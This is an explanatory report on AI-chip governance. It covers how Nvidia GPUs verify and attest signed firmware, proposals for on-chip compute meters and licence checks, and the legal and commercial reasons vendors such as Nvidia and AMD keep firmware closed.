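# Why AI chipmakers resist open governance firmware, and whether open roots of trust offer a way round

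## Firmware, signing and roots of trust on an AI chip

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres, and developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of them at once. Few companies make such chips, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so some researchers and legislators want to build some of the rules for AI into the hardware. A chip might report roughly where it is, or slow down sharply when its licence runs out. Under some proposals, the code behind these functions would also be public so that anyone could check it. Chipmakers keep most such code closed. Nvidia has also campaigned publicly against kill switches (functions by which someone other than the operator can disable a chip) and backdoors (undisclosed ways round a system's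 normal protections).

NIST, the US standards agency, describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. A data-centre GPU needs a lot of it. Besides their arithmetic units, Nvidia's recent GPUs contain several small processors that manage the chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles initialisation and allocates resources, and runs much of Nvidia's closed management code. A third, SEC2, decrypts and verifies data when the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, which hides a customer's work from the server's owner. The driver runs instead on the server's main processor and sends the GPU its commands. The server's owner can rewrite the driver, but fairly simple cryptography prevents them from rewriting the firmware.

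### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same number. If the entire firmware of a toy chip were the word "hello", SHA-256, a common hash function, would turn it into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba. If the word were "Hello" instead, the number would begin 185f8db3. The hash works as a fingerprint because anyone who has the file can recompute it, and even the smallest change to the file produces a different hash.

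A digital signature ties such a fingerprint to a particular signer. In the RSA scheme, the vendor publishes a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a second exponent *d* private. To sign a file whose hash is *h*, the vendor computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n* (ignoring padding). Anyone can check that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid *s* without *d*.

To use firmware signing, the maker of the toy chip signs the hash of "hello". When the chip powers up, it hashes whatever firmware it finds, checks the result against the signature and starts the firmware only if the two match. An owner who wants to run "Hello" instead has no signature for it, so the chip will not start. The maker could make "hello" public without weakening the scheme, because its security depends on keeping *d* private.

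### From power-on to the driver

Software that checks signatures could itself be forged, so the checking has to start in a part of the chip that nobody can alter. This small part, called the root of trust, starts first, holds the chip's secret identity and verifies whatever loads next. NIST's *roots of trust* requires these components to be secure by design because the rest of the system inherently trusts them.

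On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs the FSP fills this role. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence from the driver's side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed more of it by watching the traffic between driver and chip. Together they give this order:

1. On some boards a separate security chip starts before the GPU does and checks the FSP's firmware. An Nvidia engineer gave the reason in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*: the separate chip controls updates to the flash memory, so it makes sense for it to check the contents too.
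2. The FSP starts from read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can change after manufacture, and checks its own firmware a second time. It finishes before the driver has loaded.
3. The driver waits for a signal that the FSP is ready. It then places two firmware images in the server's memory and sends the FSP one message, containing the location of the first image, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
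4. The FSP copies the first image, verifies the signature and starts the code. This is a small loader, the "first mutable code".
5. The loader sets aside memory on the GPU, copies in the second and larger image, verifies that as well and starts it on the GSP. This is the management firmware.
6. The management firmware opens a channel to the driver, and the driver can begin to send it work.

A public key sent in the same message as a signature proves little by itself, since a forger could sign with their own private key and send the matching public key. Designs of this type usually store a fingerprint of the legitimate key in read-only memory or fuses on the chip, and check the received key against it.

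The driver has little to do in this process. On the older Ampere generation it had to steer several processors through several stages of loading, but on Hopper and Blackwell it only delivers a package that it cannot alter and waits for a response. Anyone can read the Linux driver's code for this exchange, but the code that determines what the GPU will run executes inside the chip.

### Measurement and attestation

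Signing keeps unauthorised firmware off the chip, but it doesn't let anyone check remotely what the chip is running. For that, the chip has to record measurements. A measurement is a hash of code or settings, taken before the chip uses them and stored where later code cannot change it.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on the subject, with a device that starts in stages. Read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. Because each stage's measurement is recorded before that stage runs, a kernel that has been tampered with cannot erase the evidence of the tampering.

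Attestation means signing those records and sending them to someone who can check them. The toy chip would sign a statement that it is running firmware whose hash begins 2cf24dba. A verifier compares the hash with a list of acceptable values, which Birkholz and colleagues call reference values, and passes the result to whoever decides whether to rely on the device.

Nvidia's version has the same parts. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the second key to sign its attestation reports. A report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's list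 of expected values and compares them with those in the report.

Nvidia is involved in each of these steps. A successful attestation check shows that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware matches a release Nvidia issued. A matching hash can't show whether the code in that release does the right thing. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), therefore claims too much when it presents attestation as the extra step that confirms that hardware vendors "did the right thing".

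Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts, such as which part of the chip handles attestation. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia attributed attestation to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents, and the engineer in the forum thread said that the GSP does the signing. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy between FSP and SEC2 is harmless, because both are inside the part of the chip that users must trust anyway. They are probably right, but they had to use intercepted messages and patent language to infer what each part does.

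### Who may change the code, and who may read it

Signing firmware, which restricts who may change the code a chip runs, is a separate choice from keeping it secret, which restricts who may read it. The two are easy to confuse because the management firmware on Nvidia's current GPUs is both signed and closed.

A chipmaker can publish its firmware's source code and still control which versions run on its chips. AMD (2023) published the source code for Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines on its server processors, and said that customers could now review it thoroughly. The licence for one version of this firmware lets outsiders "assess" the code, and AMD adds there that it accepts no contributions. A commenter in the forum under Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* wrote that a modified version would still need AMD's signature to run.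 A forum comment is thin evidence, but the claim fits how firmware signing generally works.

Firmware can also be secret without being signed. Before Nvidia introduced signed firmware, it did not publish its firmware's source, but its GPUs would run other people's firmware. The developers of Nouveau, an open Linux driver that volunteers wrote largely by reverse engineering, wrote some of their own. Slides from a Red Hat talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference date the start of signed firmware on Nvidia GPUs to 2014, with the second version of its Maxwell generation. That September, Nvidia sent the Nouveau developers a notice, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, warning that certain chip functions would from then on be available only to firmware that Nvidia had signed.

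A vendor can therefore publish its firmware without giving up its signing keys. But published source alone does not show outsiders what a particular chip runs. To check that, they need a reproducible build, meaning a build process that gives the same result, bit for bit, on anyone's machine. They can then build the shipped binary themselves, hash it and look for that hash in the chip's attestation report, without relying on the vendor's list of reference values. The Phoronix commenter complained that AMD's release lacked build scripts and other necessary files. If so, outsiders could read the code for bugs but could not confirm that a running processor used it.

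Even a perfect build would not remove all need to trust the vendor. The attestation report comes from read-only memory and circuits that the vendor designed, and a root of trust designed to deceive could report any hash. Checking the memory and circuits means inspecting the register-transfer level (RTL) code, the source description from which engineers make the circuits, and then comparing it with real chips.

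### Rules on the chip

A governance mechanism here is a chip function that reports, verifies or limits how or where the chip is used, on behalf of a party other than the chip's operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposals by function. Some of them work through the chip, and others through cloud companies, customs data or inspectors.

Monitoring lets an outside party see what the hardware is doing. An on-chip example is a meter that counts arithmetic operations, so that a regulator could estimate how much computation went into training a model. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, which Nvidia built for debugging and which software can reach through firmware interfaces. Ansari thinks they would be the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest against an owner determined to cheat.

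Verification means proving a specific claim. For example, a developer could run a training job inside a protected environment on the chip and send a regulator an attestation that the job stayed below a legal limit, without handing over the model or its data. With enforcement, the hardware itself constrains the user. Under one scheme, offline licensing, a GPU needs a periodically renewed cryptographic licence and drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

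These categories overlap. Ansari counts checking a chip's location as monitoring, while *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls it location verification and stresses that owners could use it to show that they still have their chips. The usual technique is to time a signed reply from the chip to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A government that then disabled any chip outside an approved region would be using the same function for enforcement.

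Ansari rates the meter, the attested training job and the licence as still needing research and development before they could be used for governance against serious adversaries. All three would also depend on the boot sequence, because an owner who could load modified firmware could stop the meter counting or delete the licence check. Almost any such mechanism therefore needs signed firmware, but the firmware need not be published. The argument for publishing it depends on who would have to believe the results.

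That argument is strongest between rival states. Neither a Chinese nor an American ministry has much reason to accept the word of a company from the other country that its chip reports only what a treaty requires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that checks or enforces rules on its use. They hold that all parties could trust the device only if it were fully open source and auditable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add less political reasons to doubt commercial designs: chipmakers hurry products to market, plan for milder attacks than a hostile intelligence service would mount, and sell to buyers who cannot easily judge security. Ordinary customers also worry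 that a mechanism that reports on their work might leak it, and O'Gara and colleagues note that companies may fear for their trade secrets.

Aarne and Petrie do not think openness would be enough. They cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two encryption standards whose specifications anyone could read. They suggest that states might have to justify every design choice to one another, or start again with a joint design. But they name some open projects as promising starting points, including Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design.

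Chipmakers also have trade secrets to protect, and the code that would carry a governance mechanism now sits beside code that took them years and a great deal of money to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a dedicated guarantee processor, which could be smaller, simpler and slower than the accelerator it monitors, and whose design a vendor could publish without revealing trade secrets. If that is right, protecting their designs does not explain the vendors' resistance. That explanation is more plausible if the governance code cannot work without exposing the firmware and circuits around it. Judging it therefore requires knowing what a vendor would have to reveal and what it would lose by doing so.

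## What accelerator vendors publish and what they keep closed

Vendors can mean several things by "open" firmware. If an accelerator's firmware contained a meter that counted arithmetic operations for a regulator, what outsiders could check about it would depend on what the vendor published or allowed.

| What the vendor offers | What an outsider could check about the meter | What would remain uncertain |
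|---|---|---|
| Documented interface | Whether the meter responds to the listed commands as described | Whether it also accepts commands the vendor left out |
| Published source | How the code counts, and whether it has bugs or hidden commands | Whether the chip runs a binary built from that source |
| Reproducible build | Whether the hash in the chip's attestation report matches the source | Whether the hardware reports the true hash |
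| Code the owner may replace | How the chip behaves with a different meter, or with none | Whether other owners' chips still run the original |
| Published RTL | How the circuits count operations, start the chip and report hashes | Whether the factory built the chip from that RTL |

A vendor can offer some of these without the others. Before 2014, for example, Nvidia's firmware was closed but replaceable. A governance mechanism that has to bind the chip's owner can't let the owner replace the firmware, so its inspectors would need readable source and a reproducible build. They would also need the RTL if they distrusted the vendor's hardware.

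### Nvidia's software, layer by layer

An application that uses an Nvidia GPU first calls user-space libraries, which run like ordinary programs, without direct access to the hardware. The main ones belong to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. The libraries call the driver's kernel modules, which run in the operating system's core and exchange messages with the GSP. The security processors on the GPU control which firmware may start.

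| Layer | What Nvidia publishes | Can the owner change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries such as CUDA | Binaries and programmers' documentation | Not from source |
| Kernel modules | Source code | Yes |
| GSP firmware | Signed binaries and part of the interface | No |
| Security-processor firmware | Signed binaries | No |
| GPU circuits | No RTL | No |

Only the kernel modules come with source code. According to Nvidia's driver manual, they are available under the MIT and GPL licences, which allow anyone to change the code, compile it and load the result. An owner who does this doesn't need a reproducible build, because they know what they compiled. But the modules work only with GSP firmware and libraries from the same driver release, so owners have less freedom than the licences suggest. Nvidia also develops the code internally and publishes a snapshot with each release, which may include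 outsiders' patches that it has reviewed.

The libraries are likely to stay closed. In the developer-forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an Nvidia employee wrote that they knew of no plans to publish the source of any other part of the driver stack. This secrecy matters less for governance than it might seem, because the libraries run on the server's own processor, where a determined owner can interfere with any software, including Nvidia's opt-in monitoring agent.

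Nvidia ships the GSP firmware as a few large binary files, each serving one or more GPU generations. Outsiders can see part of its interface because the published kernel modules contain the driver's calls to it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics drivers, complained in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, that Nvidia leaves many of these calls undocumented and may change them between releases.

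Outsiders know least about the security processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how they work on Nvidia GPUs up to the Ampere generation. A read-only boot program in the hardware checks the signature of "heavy secure" code, which has the highest privilege level and can access almost everything on the chip. That code then checks and starts "light secure" code, which includes the GSP's management firmware. A companion page, *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, describes the program that verifies other firmware after a reset. Nvidia engineers work on the driver that these pages accompany, but the FWSEC page is based only on public drivers and documents.

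### Signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

In 2014, Andy Ritger of Nvidia told the Nouveau developers in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some chip functions would require signed firmware. He wrote that the restricted set was "pretty small" but would probably grow with each hardware generation. Ritger offered to work out how Nouveau could redistribute Nvidia's binaries, but warned that Nvidia changed the firmware along with its own driver and did not promise compatibility with older versions.

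The first GPUs affected were most of the GeForce GTX 900 series. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Providing Open-Source 3D Driver Support For GeForce GTX 900 Series* dates the release of their firmware binaries to February 2016, some 17 months after Ritger's message. According to Phoronix's *That Was Fast*, Nouveau's lead developer, Ben Skeggs, had 3D games running within about a day of the release. The missing files had been holding the project up, rather than a lack of skill or effort.

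Nouveau had similar problems with the next generation, Pascal. In a 2017 conference talk, its developers reported that the 3D acceleration firmware had arrived a year after the chips went on sale, and that the power management firmware was still missing. Without it, Nouveau could not control the fans or change the clock speed. These GPUs start at a low clock speed and need software to raise it, so they ran slowly under Nouveau. The project's page, *Accelerated Open Source driver for nVidia cards*, said there was "little hope" of a fix for any GPU that required signed firmware.

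Nvidia could have released the signed binaries on the day each GPU went on sale, so signing didn't make this delay necessary. But because of signing, developers could no longer write the firmware themselves, as they had for earlier GPUs. A governance mechanism would need the same kind of restriction, and unless someone obliged the vendor to act differently, independent developers would again depend on its schedule and goodwill.

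### Open kernel modules, closed management firmware

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules. Its announcement, *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, described the code as production-ready on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs and as early test software on gaming and workstation cards. Nvidia expected outside review to improve the driver's quality and security.

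By then Nvidia had been moving some of the driver's work from the server's processor to the GSP, a processor built into its GPUs starting with Turing. Hector Martin, a developer who worked on Linux for Apple computers, looked at the firmware the day after the announcement. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware before releasing Open-Source Linux drivers* reports his conclusion that Nvidia had moved most of the kernel driver into firmware and published a driver that calls it. Martin counted almost 900 functions in the firmware and thought that patents and licences might explain the arrangement, since Nvidia may not own the right to publish everything in its driver.

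According to Nvidia's manual chapter *GSP Firmware*, the company moved driver work to the GSP, a processor inside the GPU, because it can reach the hardware with less delay than the server's processor can. That may well be true, but the move also made the open release possible, according to Nvidia's own announcement. The technical blog threedots.ovh explained that once a large part of the driver runs on the GSP, Nvidia can keep proprietary code out of the operating system's kernel without publishing that part.

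Nvidia made the open modules the default in 2024, with driver release 560. The employee in the forum thread attributed this mostly to the cost of testing several versions of the driver. Nvidia also made the open modules compulsory on Blackwell, according to its announcement of the change, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, and its driver manual now requires them on every later generation. Confidential computing also works only with the open modules.

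Nvidia's move to open kernel modules made its closed firmware harder to avoid. Owners who used the proprietary modules could set a parameter to disable the GSP firmware. The open modules have no such option, because they depend on the GSP to manage the GPU. Anyone who runs a Blackwell GPU with Nvidia's own driver therefore has to run closed management firmware, even though they can read the kernel module's source code.

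Nouveau still gained from the change. Airlie called the GSP firmware a big improvement on what Nvidia had supplied before, because Nouveau can use it to run recent GPUs at full speed. Nvidia now also contributes to Nouveau. By 2025 Skeggs was posting patches from an Nvidia address. One series of these patches, which Tabi (2025) discusses in *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, supports those generations by starting version 570.144 of the GSP firmware. The version that Nouveau first used, 535, is already deprecated.

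Nvidia's open modules do not follow the Linux kernel's design conventions, so they can't become part of Linux itself. Nova, a newer open driver to which Nvidia engineers contribute, is meant to serve as the in-kernel driver instead. According to slides from a December 2025 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Nova can start the GSP on two GPU generations, with three more in progress. Maldonado (2026) reports in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá por entregas* that support for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines is arriving in stages, with part of it in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. Like the open modules, Nova needs the closed GSP firmware. Courbot and Popple (2025), in *Add base files for r570.144 firmware bindings*, wrote that they intend to move to a more stable GSP interface that isn't tied to one firmware version. That would make outside developers'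 work easier but would not give them access to the firmware's source code.

Owners can replace the kernel modules, and some have started to. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, a substitute for Nvidia's main kernel module that its developers wrote with AI-assisted reverse engineering. It works with Nvidia's closed libraries, and the developers say it removes limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs, on video encoding and on some kinds of virtualisation. If they are right, Nvidia was enforcing those limits in a layer that owners control, and a regulator's limit in the same place would be just as easy to remove. The evidence is weaker for recent GPUs, because the developers have tested mostly on the Tesla V100, which predates the GSP, and signed firmware handles more of the management on newer chips.

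### What the file sizes show

Much of the criticism of Nvidia's firmware has been about its size. In late 2023 Nvidia added GSP binaries for three GPU generations to the Linux firmware collection, where Linux distributions get the files that drivers need. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* put them at 62 MB, compared with 80 MB for AMD's firmware folder, which covered all of its GPUs from the previous decade or more, including its data-centre accelerators.

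The comparison shows that Nvidia does more of its work in firmware. Hackaday, a technology site, also noted in 2022 that AMD and Intel use their open kernel drivers for many functions that Nvidia puts in a closed binary inside the GPU. But the numbers don't measure secrecy, because AMD's 80 MB also consists of binaries, and outsiders can't read a binary's source code whatever its size.

File size is an unreliable measure of how much code Nvidia moved into firmware. For the first open release, threedots.ovh listed 44 MB for the main part of the closed kernel driver, 6.3 MB for its open counterpart and 39 MB for the GSP firmware. The difference of about 38 MB between the two drivers overstates how much code moved, because the closed driver also contained firmware for other processors and support for older GPUs, which the open modules leave out. The blog's breakdown of the GSP file also shows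 that only about 9.7 MB of it, roughly a quarter, is executable code, and nearly all the rest is data.

A firmware file's size also doesn't indicate how much control its code has over the chip. On Ampere GPUs, the large management firmware runs at the middle privilege level, below the heavy-secure code that verifies it. Code to disable a chip on command might need only a few hundred bytes.

Nvidia has also published an open-source driver, nvgpu, that manages GPUs from the main processor, without a GSP. It was written mainly for the Tegra chips used in cars and other embedded systems, but according to threedots.ovh it also supports a few separate GPUs, including the GA100, the chip inside the A100 data-centre accelerator. Nvidia does not supply the firmware files that nvgpu would need on those GPUs, so few people can use it that way. Still, at least some of the knowledge needed to manage a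 data-centre GPU is already public. Outsiders can't establish how much, because they would have to compare nvgpu with the GSP firmware, which is closed.

### Other vendors

AMD is more open than Nvidia in the upper layers, with an open kernel driver and largely open GPU computing libraries, but its GPU firmware is mostly closed. In 2024 Tiny Corp, a start-up that builds AI computers from AMD's gaming cards, complained publicly about faults in the Micro Engine Scheduler, the firmware that decides which queued work the GPU runs next. AMD responded by promising documentation first and source code afterwards. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reports that AMD released the documentation that May without requiring a confidentiality agreement, while the source was still in internal review. The documentation covers RDNA 3, a generation of gaming and workstation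 GPUs, but not AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators.

Intel also has an open kernel driver for its GPUs. Like AMD's, it does work that Nvidia leaves to firmware, but Intel's GPUs still load closed binaries, including the code for a scheduling processor called the GuC. Outsiders have a harder time examining the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves. Google, for example, mostly rents out its TPUs through its own data centres, and customers who rent them can't take them apart or read their flash memory.

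Tenstorrent, a much smaller company than Nvidia or AMD, publishes the management firmware for its Blackhole AI accelerator cards. The firmware is built on Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small processors. Tenstorrent's *TT-ZEPHYR-PLATFORMS* repository offers the source under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though some additional parts come only as binaries.

According to the Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards*, part of this firmware runs on a processor inside the accelerator, where it collects operating data and adjusts voltage, clock speed and power. The rest runs on a separate controller on the card, which resets the accelerator, runs the fans and enforces power limits. Governance firmware could meter usage from the operating data, and could lower the clock speed when a licence expires. Tenstorrent evidently thinks it can sell accelerators even though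 competitors can read this code. But it has far less market share to protect than Nvidia, and may gain more from the goodwill of outside developers.

None of the functions the Zephyr Project lists for Blackhole involves the security tasks of checking signatures, guarding a secret identity or signing attestation reports. Nvidia, AMD and Intel do not appear to have published the source of the firmware that does these tasks on their current data-centre accelerators either.

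## Why vendors keep firmware closed: intellectual property and commercial control

Nvidia has rarely explained in public why it keeps its firmware closed. It has said more about its driver, and because it later moved much of the driver into firmware, the same reasons probably apply to the firmware. In 2008, after a group of Linux kernel developers called closed drivers harmful, Nvidia replied that its driver contained "intellectual property NVIDIA wishes to protect, both in hardware and in software", according to OSNews (2008). The reply covers both the risk that a rival might copy the code and the risk that a rival might read it to find out how the chip works.

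NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026), which includes the company's yearly filing with the US securities regulator, gives no more detail. It warns that theft or publication of Nvidia's trade secrets "could harm our competitive position and reduce acceptance of our products", but the passage does not mention firmware. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The letter to shareholders in the same document describes customers' confidence in building on Nvidia, which it credits to CUDA, as one of the company's "deepest moats". That advantage depends on CUDA's libraries and the number of people who use them, so publishing the code for a usage meter or a licence check would not weaken it.

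AMD's engineers have been more forthcoming, because AMD began opening its graphics drivers in 2007 and they had to explain to outsiders what the company was holding back. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from AMD and applies to Nvidia only by analogy.

### What publication does to legal protection

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It needs no registration, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court reasoned that owners lose their property right in a trade secret if they disclose it to people with no duty of confidentiality. The court also held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Vendors might bring a similar claim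 against a law that forced them to publish existing firmware.

Patents and copyright work differently:

| Protection | What it covers in firmware | After the vendor publishes the source |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Valuable methods and facts that outsiders don't know, such as how the scheduler picks the next job | Ends for everything the source discloses |
| Patent | An invention that the patent describes, usually for 20 years from filing | Continues, so rivals may study the method but not use it |
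| Copyright | The code as written, but not the method it carries out | Continues, so rivals may not copy the code but may write their own to do the same job |

A vendor that publishes its firmware can still hold copyright and patents on it, and the licence determines how much of those rights it gives away. Apache 2.0, which Tenstorrent uses for its management firmware, lets anyone copy the code and grants them the patent rights they need to use it. The licence on AMD's SEV firmware gives away much less, because it only lets outsiders assess the code.

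Rivals can also learn a secret by taking the product apart. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to obtain one. The European Union's trade secrets directive of the same year does too, if the person has the product lawfully and no valid contract forbids it. But disassembling a program means copying it, which may infringe copyright. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court allowed such copying where it was the only way to reach the parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect. Someone who breaks encryption to reach the code may also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which has only limited exceptions for interoperability and security research.

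Vendors add contract terms to these rules. *AMD newest ucode 0x06000832 for Piledriver-based CPUs* (cve-assign, 2016) quotes one under which users of AMD's processor microcode "may not reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" it. The team that assigns public reference numbers to security flaws quoted the term to explain why it could not send a number for a suspected fault to an open-source security mailing list. US courts have enforced similar clauses. In the European Union, such a clause can't remove a lawful user's right to decompile a program to make other software work with it.

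Closed firmware therefore gives a vendor a head start over rivals, who can often lawfully work out what the firmware does if they spend enough time and money. The head start is probably shrinking because AI can speed up reverse engineering, as it did for the developers of nvdriver, the unofficial replacement for Nvidia's kernel module.

A vendor that published its governance code would lose trade-secret protection for it, but that protection would probably be worth little. Reading how Nvidia counts operations for a regulator would not help a rival make a faster chip. If a government required the same mechanism from every vendor, none would gain an advantage by keeping its version secret. This is an inference, since no vendor appears to have put a value on such code.

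### What a rival could learn from the code

Firmware controls hardware by writing numbers to registers, which are small storage cells at fixed addresses. If writing 1 to address 40 made a chip run at half speed, anyone who read that line of source code would know where the speed control is. Thousands of such lines together reveal which units the chip has and in what order they must start.

AMD has tried to keep parts of its register documentation private. In *No, AMD Will Not Be Opening Up Its Firmware/Microcode*, Bridgman (2016), the engineer who ran AMD's open-source graphics project, recalled finding register documents that another team had partly cleaned up for a couple of computer makers. AMD removed more material and then lifted the confidentiality terms. Bridgman later learned that the documents still contained information the company should not have released. By then AMD had stopped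 producing new ones because it was sending engineers to help the computer makers in person. The company clearly cared about the slip, although nothing in the account suggests that a rival profited from it.

Some register maps are already public, though. AMD's open Linux driver contains register definitions for many generations of GPU, and NVIDIA publishes hardware documentation on GitHub. Governance code would have to name only the registers it used. Publishing the code for a meter would reveal the addresses of some counters, and publishing a licence check that slows the chip would reveal at least one speed control.

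Vendors have a better reason to keep scheduling and power-management firmware secret, because its methods can themselves be valuable. This firmware decides which queued job runs next and at what speed and voltage, so two chips with the same circuits could perform quite differently depending on how good it is. Customers have also asked for this code. Borley reports in *AMD flirting with open sourcing GPU firmware* that, after a call with AMD in March 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp posted that it did not mind if content protection stayed closed, but it needed the scheduler and the code that manages memory.

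People who work on drivers disagree about how much a rival could gain from seeing the code. Timur Kristóf, a contributor to Linux's graphics software, said that companies mainly fear competitors will glean trade secrets from open drivers (quoted in Asay, 2022, *Some suggest Nvidia's open-source driver isn't enough. They're wrong, and here's why*). Corbet (2010), in *A line in the sand for graphics drivers*, argued that hardware vendors generally come to see that the value they sell is not in their drivers, and gave wireless chip makers as an example. A commenter replied that Nvidia and ATI, the graphics company that AMD bought in 2006, won or lost sales on the quality of their Windows drivers. In 2026 a commenter on LWN argued that complex code needs no secrecy, since no competitor could copy it in a reasonable time.

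A scheduler written for one chip's circuits won't run on another's, so copying it line by line is of little use. But an engineer who reads it can still learn which of several approaches worked and skip the ones that failed. Tenstorrent publishes its power-management code, so it evidently considers this loss acceptable. A meter could report totals without disclosing how the scheduler works. But a licence check that cut performance to 1% would have to act through power management, and a vendor might reasonably worry about publishing code so closely tied to it.

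Keeping firmware closed can also hide faults. Engineers can't change a chip's circuits after manufacture, so they often work around defects in firmware, and the source code would show customers and competitors what went wrong. There is little evidence that this motivates secrecy. A poster in the Phoronix forum thread *NVIDIA Developer Talks Openly About Linux Support* wrote that some vendors other than Nvidia kept drivers closed to hide design defects, but gave no proof. AMD and Intel publish long lists of known faults in their server processors and still sell the processors. If governance code worked around a fault, such as a counter that sometimes skipped operations, a regulator would need to know about it.

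Source code can also reveal unannounced products, because engineers write the firmware for a new chip long before it goes on sale. A vendor can avoid this by waiting until launch to publish and by removing references to later chips. Nvidia already publishes its kernel modules as periodic snapshots, and the same method would work for firmware. Unreleased products are a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the code closed after launch.

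### Code and secrets that belong to others

A vendor cannot publish firmware that it doesn't have the right to publish. AMD faced this problem with the video BIOS, the firmware stored on a graphics card that describes how the card is wired. Card makers alter it before production, and Bridgman (2017), in *Almost A Decade Later, RadeonHD Stories Still Coming To Light*, wrote that as far as he knew those changes "are not ours to publish". AMD instead published the format of the BIOS tables and the program that interprets the BIOS's commands, so owners can decode the copy on their own card.

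The evidence is weaker for Nvidia. Hector Martin suggested in 2022 that other companies' licences might explain what Nvidia held back, but he was guessing from outside the company. NVIDIA's *Chapter 46. Acknowledgements*, part of its driver manual, shows that the driver includes other people's work, such as the LLVM compiler tools, but that work is open source and would not prevent publication. Nvidia very likely uses some code under stricter terms, as most large chip companies do, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is in the GSP firmware.

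Companies that license content-protection systems for films and television require chipmakers to hide the decryption steps from the user. According to Bridgman, ATI supported open drivers until about 2003, when stricter content-protection rules and its purchase of a company that already had a closed Linux driver led it to try to use closed drivers everywhere. Most data-centre accelerators don't drive a screen, so these rules should matter less for them, unless the vendor shares firmware between its gaming and data-centre products. A meter or a licence check doesn't need to handle protected video.

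Fear of patent suits could also discourage publication. In 2006 an LWN commenter reported secondhand, from acquaintances at graphics companies in Austin, that every such company infringed a dozen patents from each of the others and that all feared open source code would serve as evidence. Readers of Corbet's article disagreed about whether this fear made sense. One thought patent holders could search published source for suspicious code, another replied that nobody can find infringement by searching text, and a third pointed out that a patent holder can stop sales even if the infringement was accidental. In its annual filing, Nvidia lists damages, lost profits and bans on selling products among the possible results of patent cases, and says it has agreed to cover some other companies' costs if they are sued. The stakes are therefore high, but none of this proves that Nvidia closes its firmware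 to avoid detection.

Before a company can publish old code, someone has to check all of it for these problems. CNX Software's *Open ARM GPU Drivers FOSDEM 2013 Video and Call to ARM Management* (2013) summarised a talk on phone GPUs by Luc Verhaegen, a developer who reverse-engineered graphics drivers. It called opening an existing driver "a legal nightmare" and named this as the main obstacle. More recently, AMD has had delays with openSIL, its project to publish the code that initialises its processors. TechPowerUp (2025) reported that AMD had promised a version for one family of consumer chips by the end of 2024 and then by mid-2025, and had missed both dates. AMD's engineers blamed delays in getting approval to publish. TechPowerUp added that such code can expose details of the processor's internal design, although the engineers did not give this as the cause.

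Companies have avoided much of this work by writing new code for publication, as Intel and ATI did with their open graphics drivers. Most governance code does not exist yet, so a vendor could do the same. Its engineers could leave out other companies' code from the start, and its lawyers would have a few thousand lines to check instead of millions, though new code can still infringe a patent.

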